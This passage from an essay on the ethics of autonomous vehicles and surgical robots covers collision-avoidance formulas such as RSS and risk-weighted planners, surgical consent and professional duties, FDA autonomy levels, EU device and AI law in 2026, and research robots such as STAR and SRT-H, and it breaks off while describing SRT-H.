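When no path satisfies every constraint, engineers usually use soft constraints, which hold whenever the planner can satisfy them and otherwise add a very high penalty. Engineers can rank these constraints by giving some higher penalties than others. Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics: the car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist; it should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule; and it should not hit any other object, unless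 avoiding it would break one of the first two.

To follow this ranking, a car needs only to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it, without estimating injuries, which its sensors are poorly equipped to do. Using injury estimates can also penalise people for wearing helmets. The researcher Noah Goodall imagined a car that chooses to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. But taken literally, the ranking requires the car to crash into another vehicle at speed if that is the only way to avoid brushing against a pedestrian at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton concede that their rules will not always give the best outcome, but think society might accept this in return for clarity.

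### A formula for keeping a safe distance

A constraint against collisions leaves open how cautious a car must be before a collision is imminent. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driving-systems company Mobileye, try to define that caution in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts one interpretation of the legal duty of care into mathematics. No design can promise that a car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if neighbouring cars steer into it. Under RSS, the car should instead never cause an accident, and it should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes.

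The model starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't force your way into a gap that is too small.
3. Having priority does not entitle you to insist on it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead. In simplified notation it is

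*d* = *v*·*r* + ½·*a*·*r*² + (*v* + *a*·*r*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *d* is the safe gap in metres, *v* is the car's own speed and *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The response time *r* is the delay before the car starts braking, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that delay. The car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the vehicle ahead. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

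The first two terms add up to the distance the car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last, which the car may subtract, is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking.

For two cars travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), with illustrative values of *r* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 7 + 0.25 + 22.5 − 12.25 = 17.5 metres. If the gap falls below that, the rear car has half a second to start braking and must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never run into the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse.

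Much of the ethical judgement lies in choosing *B*. If the car had to assume that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the gap would grow to almost 30 metres. If it could assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², about 13 metres would be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the most cautious assumption would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set such values because the values determine what drivers may expect of one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving, combined with a permission to drive assertively. The line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

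RSS avoids many of the conflicts found in other sets of constraints. Each nearby road user sets a limit on how fast the car may accelerate, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all, because the duties do not require opposite actions. If the model also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) went further and checked the rules for following and stopping with a theorem prover, software that verifies a mathematical proof step by step. The proof shows that the rules prevent collisions in that direction of travel, and the paper's method extends it from the model to the program code. No cost function provides this kind of guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the car's decisions, so it fails if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead or the road is icier than the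 value of *b* allows for.

RSS is less convincing about people on foot. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious around them. On some roads with pavements, a car may assume that nobody will suddenly run into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light. The car may approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", and it is not responsible for hitting her if she steps out too late for it to stop. It must still brake if that could prevent the collision. But a careful driver passing a school at home time does worry about people on the pavement, whether or not she would be to blame for hitting them. RSS would require more care near schools if someone classified every street there as residential, but its mathematics doesn't require that classification.

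### The child behind the parked van

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a child behind a parked car as an example of limited visibility. They reject the most cautious assumption, that every hidden spot contains something moving towards the car at the worst possible speed, because it would make driving far too defensive. The car has to assume something milder, and a simplified version of their formula shows where that assumption enters.

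Suppose a child steps out *d* metres ahead and stands still, and the car is travelling at a steady speed *v*. Then *u* and *a* are both zero, and the car stops in time if

*v*·*r* + *v*² / (2*b*) ≤ *d*

The highest safe speed is therefore

*v* = √(*b*²*r*² + 2*bd*) − *br*

With illustrative values of *d* = 5 metres and *b* = 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds can travel at up to about 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h). A driver who needs a full second has to keep to about 3.9 metres per second (14 km/h). Fast reactions help a great deal, but the car still has to slow down. At 40 km/h, the robotaxi from the opening example would need about 12 metres to stop, even if it reacted in 0.3 seconds.

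The result depends heavily on *d*:

| Distance at which the child appears | Highest safe speed, reacting in 0.3 s | Highest safe speed, reacting in 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 36 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 5 m | 23 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 2 m | 13 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 1 m | 8 km/h | 3 km/h |

Engineers can measure *r* and *b* on a test track, but somebody has to choose *d*, because a child can step out at any distance, including directly in front of the bumper, where no moving car could stop. Choosing *d* means deciding how close a child may appear before the car no longer has to be able to stop for her. That is an ethical judgement, even if the software receives it as a number in metres. The rule suggested earlier, never to pass a blind gap beside a school faster than 15 km/h, also involves this judgement, because with a 0.3-second reaction it amounts to setting *d* at about 2.5 metres. At the 17 mph of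 the Waymo car in Santa Monica, *d* would be about 6.4 metres.

To help choose *d*, a company could record how often children step out near schools, at what times and how far ahead of the car. It could use these records to estimate how likely each value of *d* is to fail, but not to determine how many failures are acceptable. A car can also pass further from the vans, which lets it see into the gaps earlier and gives a running child further to go.

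Another weakness of the stopping condition is that it treats every collision alike. A car fails the test whether it hits a child at 5 km/h or at 30 km/h. To distinguish between these collisions, the planner has to estimate how much harm each would cause.

### Sharing out the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner that does this for everyone on the road. They work at the Technical University of Munich. Their planner generates a set of possible paths, and a neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, giving a spread of probabilities around each person's most likely route. From these predictions, the planner calculates each person's probability of a collision, *p*, and multiplies it by the estimated harm, *H*:

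risk = *p* × *H*

*H* runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to derive it as the chance of a serious injury, given how sharply the crash would change the person's speed and where the impact would fall. The lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95 per cent of the combined change in speed. The model does not use age, sex or other personal characteristics, and it does not rank death against lifelong disability. A person's risk on a given path is the highest value it reaches at any moment.

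The planner then applies five principles. The first is a ceiling on acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would push anyone's risk above the ceiling, the car stays behind. It may exceed the ceiling only when no permitted path is left, and in that case the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimizes only the risk cost.

The other four principles make up the risk cost:

risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − *w*₁ × responsibility discount

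The average risk reflects the utilitarian aim of minimizing total risk. The average difference in risk, taken over every pair of people, reflects equal treatment and keeps the car from concentrating the danger on one person. The third term gives priority to the worst-off, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. It uses the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, and the exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks that harm to compensate for leaving out its probability. The discount gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule or chose to travel in a heavy vehicle.

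These principles can disagree. Suppose a car with one passenger wants to pass a cyclist while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist, or it can move out so far that it cannot touch him but might scrape the oncoming car. The figures are invented, and the risks are in millionths:

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 |
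| Oncoming driver | 0 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 |
| Total risk | 60 | 80 |
| Highest individual risk | 60 | 40 |
| Greatest harm, *H* | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Passing close has the lower total risk, but all of it falls on the cyclist, who would also suffer by far the worst injury in a crash. Moving out protects him but exposes two other people to a smaller risk each. The car would pass close under the principle of lowest total risk, but move out under either priority for the worst-off or equal treatment.

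The planner's choice then depends on the weights and on the exponent γ. If equal treatment is left out and the average risk and the worst-off term have the same weight, the planner moves out when γ is 20. When γ is 30, the worst-off term shrinks to almost nothing and the planner passes close to the cyclist. An engineer who adjusted γ to make the car drive more smoothly might never notice that she had also changed who bears the danger.

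The responsibility principle raises a different worry. If a child runs out between parked cars where the law forbids crossing, the planner may treat her as responsible and give her risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, but say that an algorithm can use only the information available to it. Because the planner is designed to ignore age, so that it does not value one life above another, it cannot treat a child as less responsible than an adult.

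The formula printed in the preprint also contains an error. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the planner should never gain from endangering a responsible person, but the formula averages the risks and adds up the discounts. With four people on the road, one of them half responsible, it would reward the planner for raising that person's risk. The formula should average the discounts as well.

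Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some taken from recordings of real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed routes and did not react to the car.

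Most of the risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison focused on the hundred highest for each group of people. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks for every group than the standard planner did. Risks to the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under the ethical one. If that result holds on real roads, a car can protect people outside it with little added risk to those inside.

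The simulated crashes support this less clearly. When the researchers added up the harm from these collisions, it was about the same for vulnerable road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, and consider the main result essentially confirmed. The small sample may well be the explanation. But pedestrians care about actual collisions, and a reduction in the risks that the planner itself calculates mostly shows that it works as programmed.

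Geisslinger and colleagues don't say what the weights or the ceiling should be. They want a social consensus among all road users to settle them, and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might prefer different values. Leaving the choice to individuals would be a mistake. The researchers' own argument for a fair planner begins with evidence that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs, and a passenger who controlled the weights could turn the fair planner back into the selfish one without the cyclist having any say.

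The harm estimates are also uncertain. Gerdes and Thornton had already doubted the value of detailed calculations about objects that a car may not have identified correctly. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that their risk model is simplified, since the only uncertainty it includes is about where other road users will go, and that any bias in it will influence the car's decisions. They reply that perfect solutions will probably never exist, and that this is no reason to leave ethics out of the software. That is a fair point, because a planner without a harm estimate still distributes harm. But it doesn't show that a detailed estimate is better than a crude ranking that puts pedestrians first, and they did not compare the two in their experiment.

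*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners usually treat risk as potential harm to the automated car, and proposes one that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. An engineer could then check what the car would do if it minimised a cyclist's risk instead of its own. This would help to reveal settings that favour the car over other road users, although someone must still decide how much each perspective counts.

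### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Most of a car's decisions carry little risk of a crash, but they still involve the law, the passenger's schedule and other people's comfort. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts in automated driving about one such case. Twelve were from universities and six from industry, and their fields included motion planning, safety, ethics, psychology and law.

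After some general questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, the experts watched a short video. In it, an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The experts said what they thought would happen next and why.

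Suryana and colleagues identified thirteen kinds of reasons in the answers to the general questions, including safety, obedience to the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly mentioned the law and safety, while those who predicted overtaking gave a wider range of reasons. Several thought the car *should* overtake, because a long queue behind a bicycle frustrates drivers and may become dangerous, and because a car close behind makes the cyclist uncomfortable. The only expert who said the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one who specialised in the law.

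Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law would interfere with legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do what is practical, as long as safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it must be justified and limited.

This is close to Gerdes and Thornton's advice about the blocked lane, and it is more plausible for a cyclist on an open road than for a speed limit outside a school. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers asked experts, but no cyclists, what the car would do, so the opinions about what it should do came only from experts who volunteered them. Five experts expected a human driver to take over and overtake, which can't happen in a robotaxi without one.

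The guidelines also leave the hardest part, deciding how much risk to allow, to the programmer. Moving into the opposite lane always carries some risk, so "fully maintained" has to mean that the risk stays below some limit. One of the experts remarked that a car allowed no risk might never move. Suryana and colleagues don't propose a limit, and they built no planner to test the guidelines. Safety was cited as a reason both to stay behind the cyclist and to pass him, so putting it first does not settle what to do. A programmer could write the exceptions into the rule itself, as rule languages for care robots allow, but would still need a number for the limit.

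### What runs in cars on the road

Much less is public about the planners in cars that carry passengers. Gerdes and Thornton report that the kind of algorithm they describe has run on test vehicles. The Munich planner's code is public, but its published test was entirely in simulation. The 2017 RSS paper is a proposal from a company with products to sell, and it doesn't show that any car on the road follows the formula.

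Incidents and investigations reveal only parts of the rules that companies give their cars. Google let its cars exceed the speed limit, so at least one company treated that rule as negotiable, though the report dates from 2014 and is weak evidence about today's cars. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco was following an instruction to pull over after a side impact. American investigators are still examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, which they would probably not need to do if the company had published its rules.

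Learned policies make inspection harder, because they may contain no single number for the value of a cyclist's safety. RSS can help because its definitions don't depend on how the rest of the software works. A learned policy could propose each movement, and a separate check could reject any that left too small a gap. A regulator could then inspect the values of *r*, *b* and *B* without understanding the policy. The check would still need a value for how close a hidden child might appear.

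## What does surgery require that driving does not?

Keeping well clear of people satisfies most of the ethical requirements on an autonomous car. A surgical robot has to cut through healthy tissue to reach the diseased part, so early in the operation the patient is worse off than before it began. A planner that minimizes harm to people over the next few seconds, as a car's does, would never make the first incision.

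Surgeons justify the harm done early in an operation by what the whole operation should achieve, compared with what would happen to the patient without it. If a robot removes a diseased length of bowel and halts before joining the two ends, the patient has all of the injury and little of the benefit, so "when in doubt, stop" is a poor rule for a surgical robot. For each stage of the operation, the robot's designers have to work out whether carrying on, backing out or making a temporary repair would hurt the patient least.

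The surgeon also acts for one person. The Munich planner adds up the risks to everyone nearby, which suits driving because everyone on the street is owed some care. During an operation the patient comes first, so a surgeon may not remove more tissue than the treatment requires just to supply a laboratory.

The patient also has to agree to surgery. Under English law, it is battery to operate on a mentally capable adult without her consent, even if the surgery is flawless and benefits her. A surgical robot could therefore wrong a patient even if it made every movement correctly, whereas a car doesn't need a pedestrian's permission to pass her with proper care.

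### Four principles and a professional code

Medical students usually learn medical ethics through four principles, which the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, so a surgeon should operate only if she expects the patient to gain. Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm, which in surgery has to mean doing no more harm than the treatment requires. Respect for autonomy leaves the decision to the patient, even if she refuses an operation that would save her life. Justice concerns who gets treated, how soon and at whose expense.

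Justice is easy to overlook with robots because much of it depends on decisions people make before anyone switches the machine on. In *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), a collection edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier, Adam Henschke argues that when money is short, health systems should fund nurses, nursing homes and family carers before expensive machines that may serve only the very rich. A robot can also treat patients unequally during surgery. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a 2025 draft for an American surgeons' society, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues warn that software trained mainly on one group of patients may give worse guidance for others.

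The four principles come without a ranking, which is a problem for anyone who wants to program them. Susan and Michael Anderson, in the same 2015 collection, propose identifying the ethically relevant features of each possible action, treating them as duties, and adding a principle for resolving conflicts between them. Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas object that such duties are not the only way to capture the complexity of ethical decisions. They argue that a form of utilitarianism can be just as sophisticated and can reach the same verdict in the Andersons' own medical case. But if rival theories lead to the same verdict, we can't use that case to choose which theory to put in a robot. Tatjana Kochetkova more modestly suggests using machines only where a professional code already specifies what to do.

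The General Medical Council's *Good Medical Practice*, whose current edition took effect in January 2024, is the code for doctors in the UK. Doctors must recognise and work within the limits of their competence, consult colleagues where appropriate, and meet their duty of candour to patients, which includes an apology. For a surgeon in the middle of an operation, these duties mean changing the plan when the findings change, stopping when going on would do more harm than good, and calling for help in time. The table restates each duty as a requirement on a robot.

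| The surgeon's duty | What a robot would have to do | Can engineers state it precisely? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid needless harm | Keep the blade out of a marked zone around an artery | Yes, as a distance |
| Work within her competence | Refuse operations and anatomy outside those its makers tested | Partly: a list of operations is easy to write, but unusual anatomy is hard to recognise |
| Change the plan when findings change | Pause when the tissue differs from the plan by a set amount, then find a better plan | The pause, yes; the better plan, no |
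| Stop when going on would do more harm | Move to a safe state worked out for each stage | Largely for milling bone; not yet where tissue bleeds and shifts |
| Call for help | Alert a surgeon early enough for her to act | The alarm, yes; knowing when it is out of its depth, only partly |
| Keep to what the patient agreed | Carry out only the steps on an approved list | Yes for the list; no for what she would have wanted after a surprise |
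| Tell the patient what happened | Record every movement, image and warning | The record, yes; the explanation and apology remain the surgeon's |
| Decide not to operate | Recognise that this patient is better off without surgery | Not yet |

The zone around the artery is the clearest case. The software needs a rule that the tip of the blade never comes closer to the artery than a distance *m*, where

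*m* = registration error + tissue movement + (blade speed × reaction time) + spare margin

Registration means matching the scan to the patient's body. With invented figures of 1 mm for registration error, 2 mm for breathing, a blade speed of 10 mm per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 1 mm to spare, *m* is 5 mm. The robot can follow that rule as strictly as a car follows a speed limit, provided the error figures are right. That is a significant condition because, as Guzman and colleagues point out, regulators have no standard measure of how well a system performs registration.

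Even a precise rule can be wrong. If the tumour lies 3 mm from the artery, the robot can't reach all of it, and someone has to decide whether to shrink the margin or leave some cancer behind. If the artery starts to bleed, the same rule keeps the robot from clamping it. Surgeons cross such boundaries when they have a good reason, so the rule needs an exception that a surgeon can invoke quickly.

Several of the other duties depend on the robot detecting when a situation is outside its experience. Mark Waser, also in *Machine Medical Ethics*, says a basic requirement for a medical machine is that it recognise situations that are beyond its expertise and need a human specialist. He also expects that documenting how a machine reaches its decisions will prove more important than the individual decisions. That may be true of software that recommends a drug, because a doctor can read the reasoning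 before acting on it. But if a surgical robot cuts the bile duct, even a perfect record helps only the investigation and later patients, not the patient who was injured.

Deciding not to operate is the hardest item in the table. A man of 84 with a slow-growing tumour might rather spend the summer in his garden than recovering in hospital. Software can estimate his chances of surviving the operation and of dying from the tumour if he refuses it. But a scan can't show how much the summer matters to him, and he may not know himself until somebody asks the right question. Records of past operations are a poor source for learning when not to operate, because they include only patients whose surgeons decided to operate. The decision can also arise during an operation. A surgeon who opens the abdomen and finds that the cancer has spread may close it again without removing anything, whereas a robot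 that only follows a plan would carry on.

### What to tell the patient about the machine

Doctors in the UK must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the case of a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not mentioned a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he was born with severe disabilities.

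By that test, a patient should first hear what the machine will do. "Robotic surgery" can mean that the surgeon controls every movement from a console, or that she watches while the robot grinds away bone. A patient can't tell which from the phrase alone, and some people would care about the difference even if the risks were equal.

If the software learned from examples, the patient has reason to ask whose operations were used, whether they included people like her, and whether anyone has changed the software since its trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled devices agree a plan for modifications in advance and make them without a new submission. This is sensible for fixing faults, but the version that operates on her may differ from the one that produced the published results.

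A patient's surgeon may not know whether a robot uses machine learning. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) compared official records with product websites and found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that the FDA's summaries did not mention. They didn't establish why. A surgeon who relied on the FDA's summary could have told a patient that no machine learning was involved while the maker was advertising it.

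Patients also need to know what happens if the machine fails. *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement* (Honl et al., 2003) reports a trial of ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot. The system failed in 13 of the 74 operations attempted with it, and the surgeons finished those by hand. Of the other 61 patients, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 who had manual surgery. Those figures are weak evidence about today's robots, but they show why a patient who is told that the surgeon can take over should also hear how often that happens, and whether this surgeon still does the operation by hand often enough to be good at it.

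The *Montgomery* test depends on what is significant to the patient, so it doesn't require surgeons to explain the engineering. This answers most of the objection that surgeons don't describe their staplers and that a long account of software would obscure the risks that matter. A surgeon can say in ten seconds, "I will plan the cut, the robot will make it, and I can stop it at any time and finish by hand."

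Once the patient is under anaesthetic, nobody can ask her anything else. Surgeons who find something unexpected rely on what they discussed with her beforehand and on what they know about her. A robot that could change its own plan would need the patient's limits in advance, in a form its software could use.

### Robots that carry out a plan by themselves

Lee and colleagues counted the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older machines with new clearances in that period. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, where the surgeon has continuous control. Four (8%) were at level 2, three (6%) were at level 3, and none were higher. The level 3 robots mill bone for knee and hip replacements, guide needles for prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles for transplants.

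No newer count seems to have replaced this one. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still gives the 86% and 6%. It describes the 6% as robots that can do tasks such as suturing by themselves, but none of the three robots in the original count sutures.

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but their table supports this only for level 2, where three of the four robots first gained clearance in 2017 or later. Two of the three level 3 robots date from 2011 and the third from 2015. The count also covers only machines that the FDA classes as moderate-risk, which excludes the lasers that reshape the cornea because they reach the American market by a stricter route. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper on computerised operating theatres, says that these lasers already work at level 4, because the surgeon sets the parameters and positions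 the eye, then supervises while the laser cuts in a programmed sequence. It also puts bone-milling robots at level 4, one level higher than Lee and colleagues do.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 divides a surgical robot's autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. These functions describe what the robot does more fully than a single autonomy grade, and they make robots easier to compare.

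| | Generates the plan | Selects it | Executes it | Monitors, and can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci (general surgery) | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon |
| AquaBeam (prostate) | Surgeon, from live images | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon |
| Cornea-reshaping laser | Surgeon sets the parameters | Surgeon | Laser | Surgeon |
| TSolution One (knee and hip) | Planning software | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon |

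In every row the surgeon selects the plan and must separately approve it before the machine cuts. The machines that cut by themselves also work on parts of the body that a surgeon can image and either hold still or track. Unlike bowel, bone keeps its shape when a tool touches it. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists hard-tissue surgery and biopsies among the areas where robot use has grown.

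AquaBeam shows how a surgeon and a robot can divide the work. It treats an enlarged prostate, which squeezes the urethra and makes it hard to pass urine. The surgeon inserts a camera and a nozzle through the urethra and an ultrasound probe through the rectum. She draws an outline on the ultrasound picture around the tissue to remove, avoiding the muscle that controls continence and the ducts that carry semen. She then presses a pedal, and the robot moves a high-pressure jet of salt water along the outline. The jet stops if she lifts her foot. Because the jet is cold and doesn't seal blood vessels, she treats the bleeding afterwards.

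Gilling, Barber and colleagues tested the system in *WATER* (2018), a trial sponsored by the system's manufacturer. They randomly assigned 181 men to AquaBeam or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon shaves the prostate from inside with a heated wire loop. After six months, symptoms had improved by 16.9 points on a 35-point scale with the robot and 15.1 with the standard operation, so the robot was at least as good at relieving them. By three months, 26% of the robot's patients had had at least one of the complications that the trial counted, compared with 42% of the others. Among sexually active men, 10% lost the ability to ejaculate after the robotic operation and 36% after the standard one. The cutting took 4 minutes with the robot and 27 with the standard method, but the two operations took about the same time overall.

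These are good results for a machine that cuts by itself, but they don't show that autonomy produced them. The trial compared a robot using a cold water jet with surgeons using a hot wire, so both the tool and its operator differed. Separating their effects would have required a third group in which surgeons steered the water jet themselves. Only 116 men had the robotic operation, too few to reveal a rare disaster.

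The surgeon can also draw the outline to reflect the patient's wishes. A man who cares strongly about ejaculation can ask the surgeon to leave more tissue around the ducts, at some risk of a weaker stream. Another man might choose the opposite. Once the surgeon has drawn the outline, the robot will follow it to within a small distance, without any representation of why the patient chose it. This works because the surgeon asked the patient first and because his choice, unlike the 84-year-old's wish for a summer in the garden, can be drawn as an outline.

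### Device law in late 2026

American law has no separate category for autonomous surgical robots. The FDA classifies devices by risk, and when Lee and colleagues wrote, it placed every surgical robot in the middle risk class. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, as AquaBeam did in 2017, and then serve as the comparison for later devices. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Only 19 of the 49 robots were submitted with clinical test data, but these included all three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2.

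The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, such machines need a surgeon's direct and continuous control. That is hard to reconcile with a robot that mills a thigh bone while the surgeon watches. The agency accepts such robots because a surgeon reviews the plan first, but Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough at higher levels of autonomy. They also describe "predicate creep", in which each device differs only slightly from the last, but the final one is far more complex than anything the FDA examined from scratch. Robots could become autonomous through such small changes.

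Some expect the FDA to require premarket approval for surgical robots at autonomy levels 4 and 5. Lee and colleagues think this would bring more rigorous evaluation but might keep smaller companies out. Guzman and colleagues propose a high-risk tier for any technology that can begin an irreversible action on its own, with randomised trials required before approval. Irreversibility is a good criterion, because there is no time to get a second opinion once a robot makes a wrong cut. Their examples are less convincing, because they include Versius, even though the surgeon controls its every movement.

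The European Union applies two laws to medical devices that use AI. The Medical Devices Regulation requires an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight, data quality, logging and monitoring after sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, as is the case for the great majority.

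Medical device manufacturers wanted a single set of rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), their trade association, MedTech Europe, said it was disappointed that industrial AI received an exemption in May and medical devices did not. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July. It keeps medical devices under the AI Act but postpones their high-risk duties by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission must also specify by August 2027 where equivalent duties in device law can replace those in the AI Act.

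The delay may last much longer for some robots. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2030 that has never had to comply with them.

The AI Act's coverage also depends on whether a machine contains AI, which is separate from whether it cuts by itself. The Act's definition of AI covers software that infers what to do from its inputs, but not programs that only follow rules written by people. It might therefore exclude a robot that moves a jet along a surgeon's outline, yet could include an AI feature that a surgeon only consults. Many robots will combine rule-based and AI functions, and MedTech Europe told the Commission in September that such devices face legal uncertainty, according to Arnold &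 Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have device law become the main framework for medical AI. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes taking medical AI out of the AI Act's core rules. The campaign group argues that safety depends on how health professionals use a system as well as on its design, and that officials would have to rebuild the lost safeguards piece by piece in other laws. How professionals use a system matters especially for surgical robots, because their main safeguard at present is a surgeon ready to stop them.

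On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed the reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, and some product updates to be exempted from full reassessment. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the warning could still be right, especially about updates that change how a robot cuts. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states' governments.

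## How far can robots operate on their own?

Hospitals can already buy machines that mill bone or cut prostate tissue by themselves, but only after a surgeon has approved where they will cut. Soft tissue is harder to operate on autonomously. A gallbladder or a loop of bowel shifts when an instrument pulls on it, so a plan made a minute ago may already be wrong, and the robot has to work out its next movement from live images.

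Axel Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins University built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), one of the first robots to perform surgery on its own in a living animal. In 2022 STAR stitched two ends of intestine together in four pigs, a join that can leak dangerously after even a small mistake. TechRound reports Krieger's view that STAR did this better than human surgeons. But STAR needed a great deal of preparation. It followed near-infrared markers on the tissue through a specially built endoscope, and engineers had written its sequence of steps by hand, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about a later machine. In a university announcement that Healthcare in Europe published as *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help*, Krieger likened STAR to a robot that drives "along a carefully mapped route".

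Most other research was further from clinical use. A review of 129 studies from January 2010 to May 2022 on AI for use during robotic operations found no clinical investigation on humans. Researchers used simulations or inorganic materials in 116 of the studies, organic tissue outside the body in nine, and live pigs in four. In three-quarters of the studies, the system only assisted a surgeon who kept continuous control.

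### Eight gallbladders outside the body

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that chooses its own next step. The team, mainly from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, used a research version of the da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally control by hand. They gave it one phase of a gallbladder removal to perform. An artery and a duct that carries bile connect the gallbladder to the body. The robot had to close each of these tubes with three clips and then cut it.

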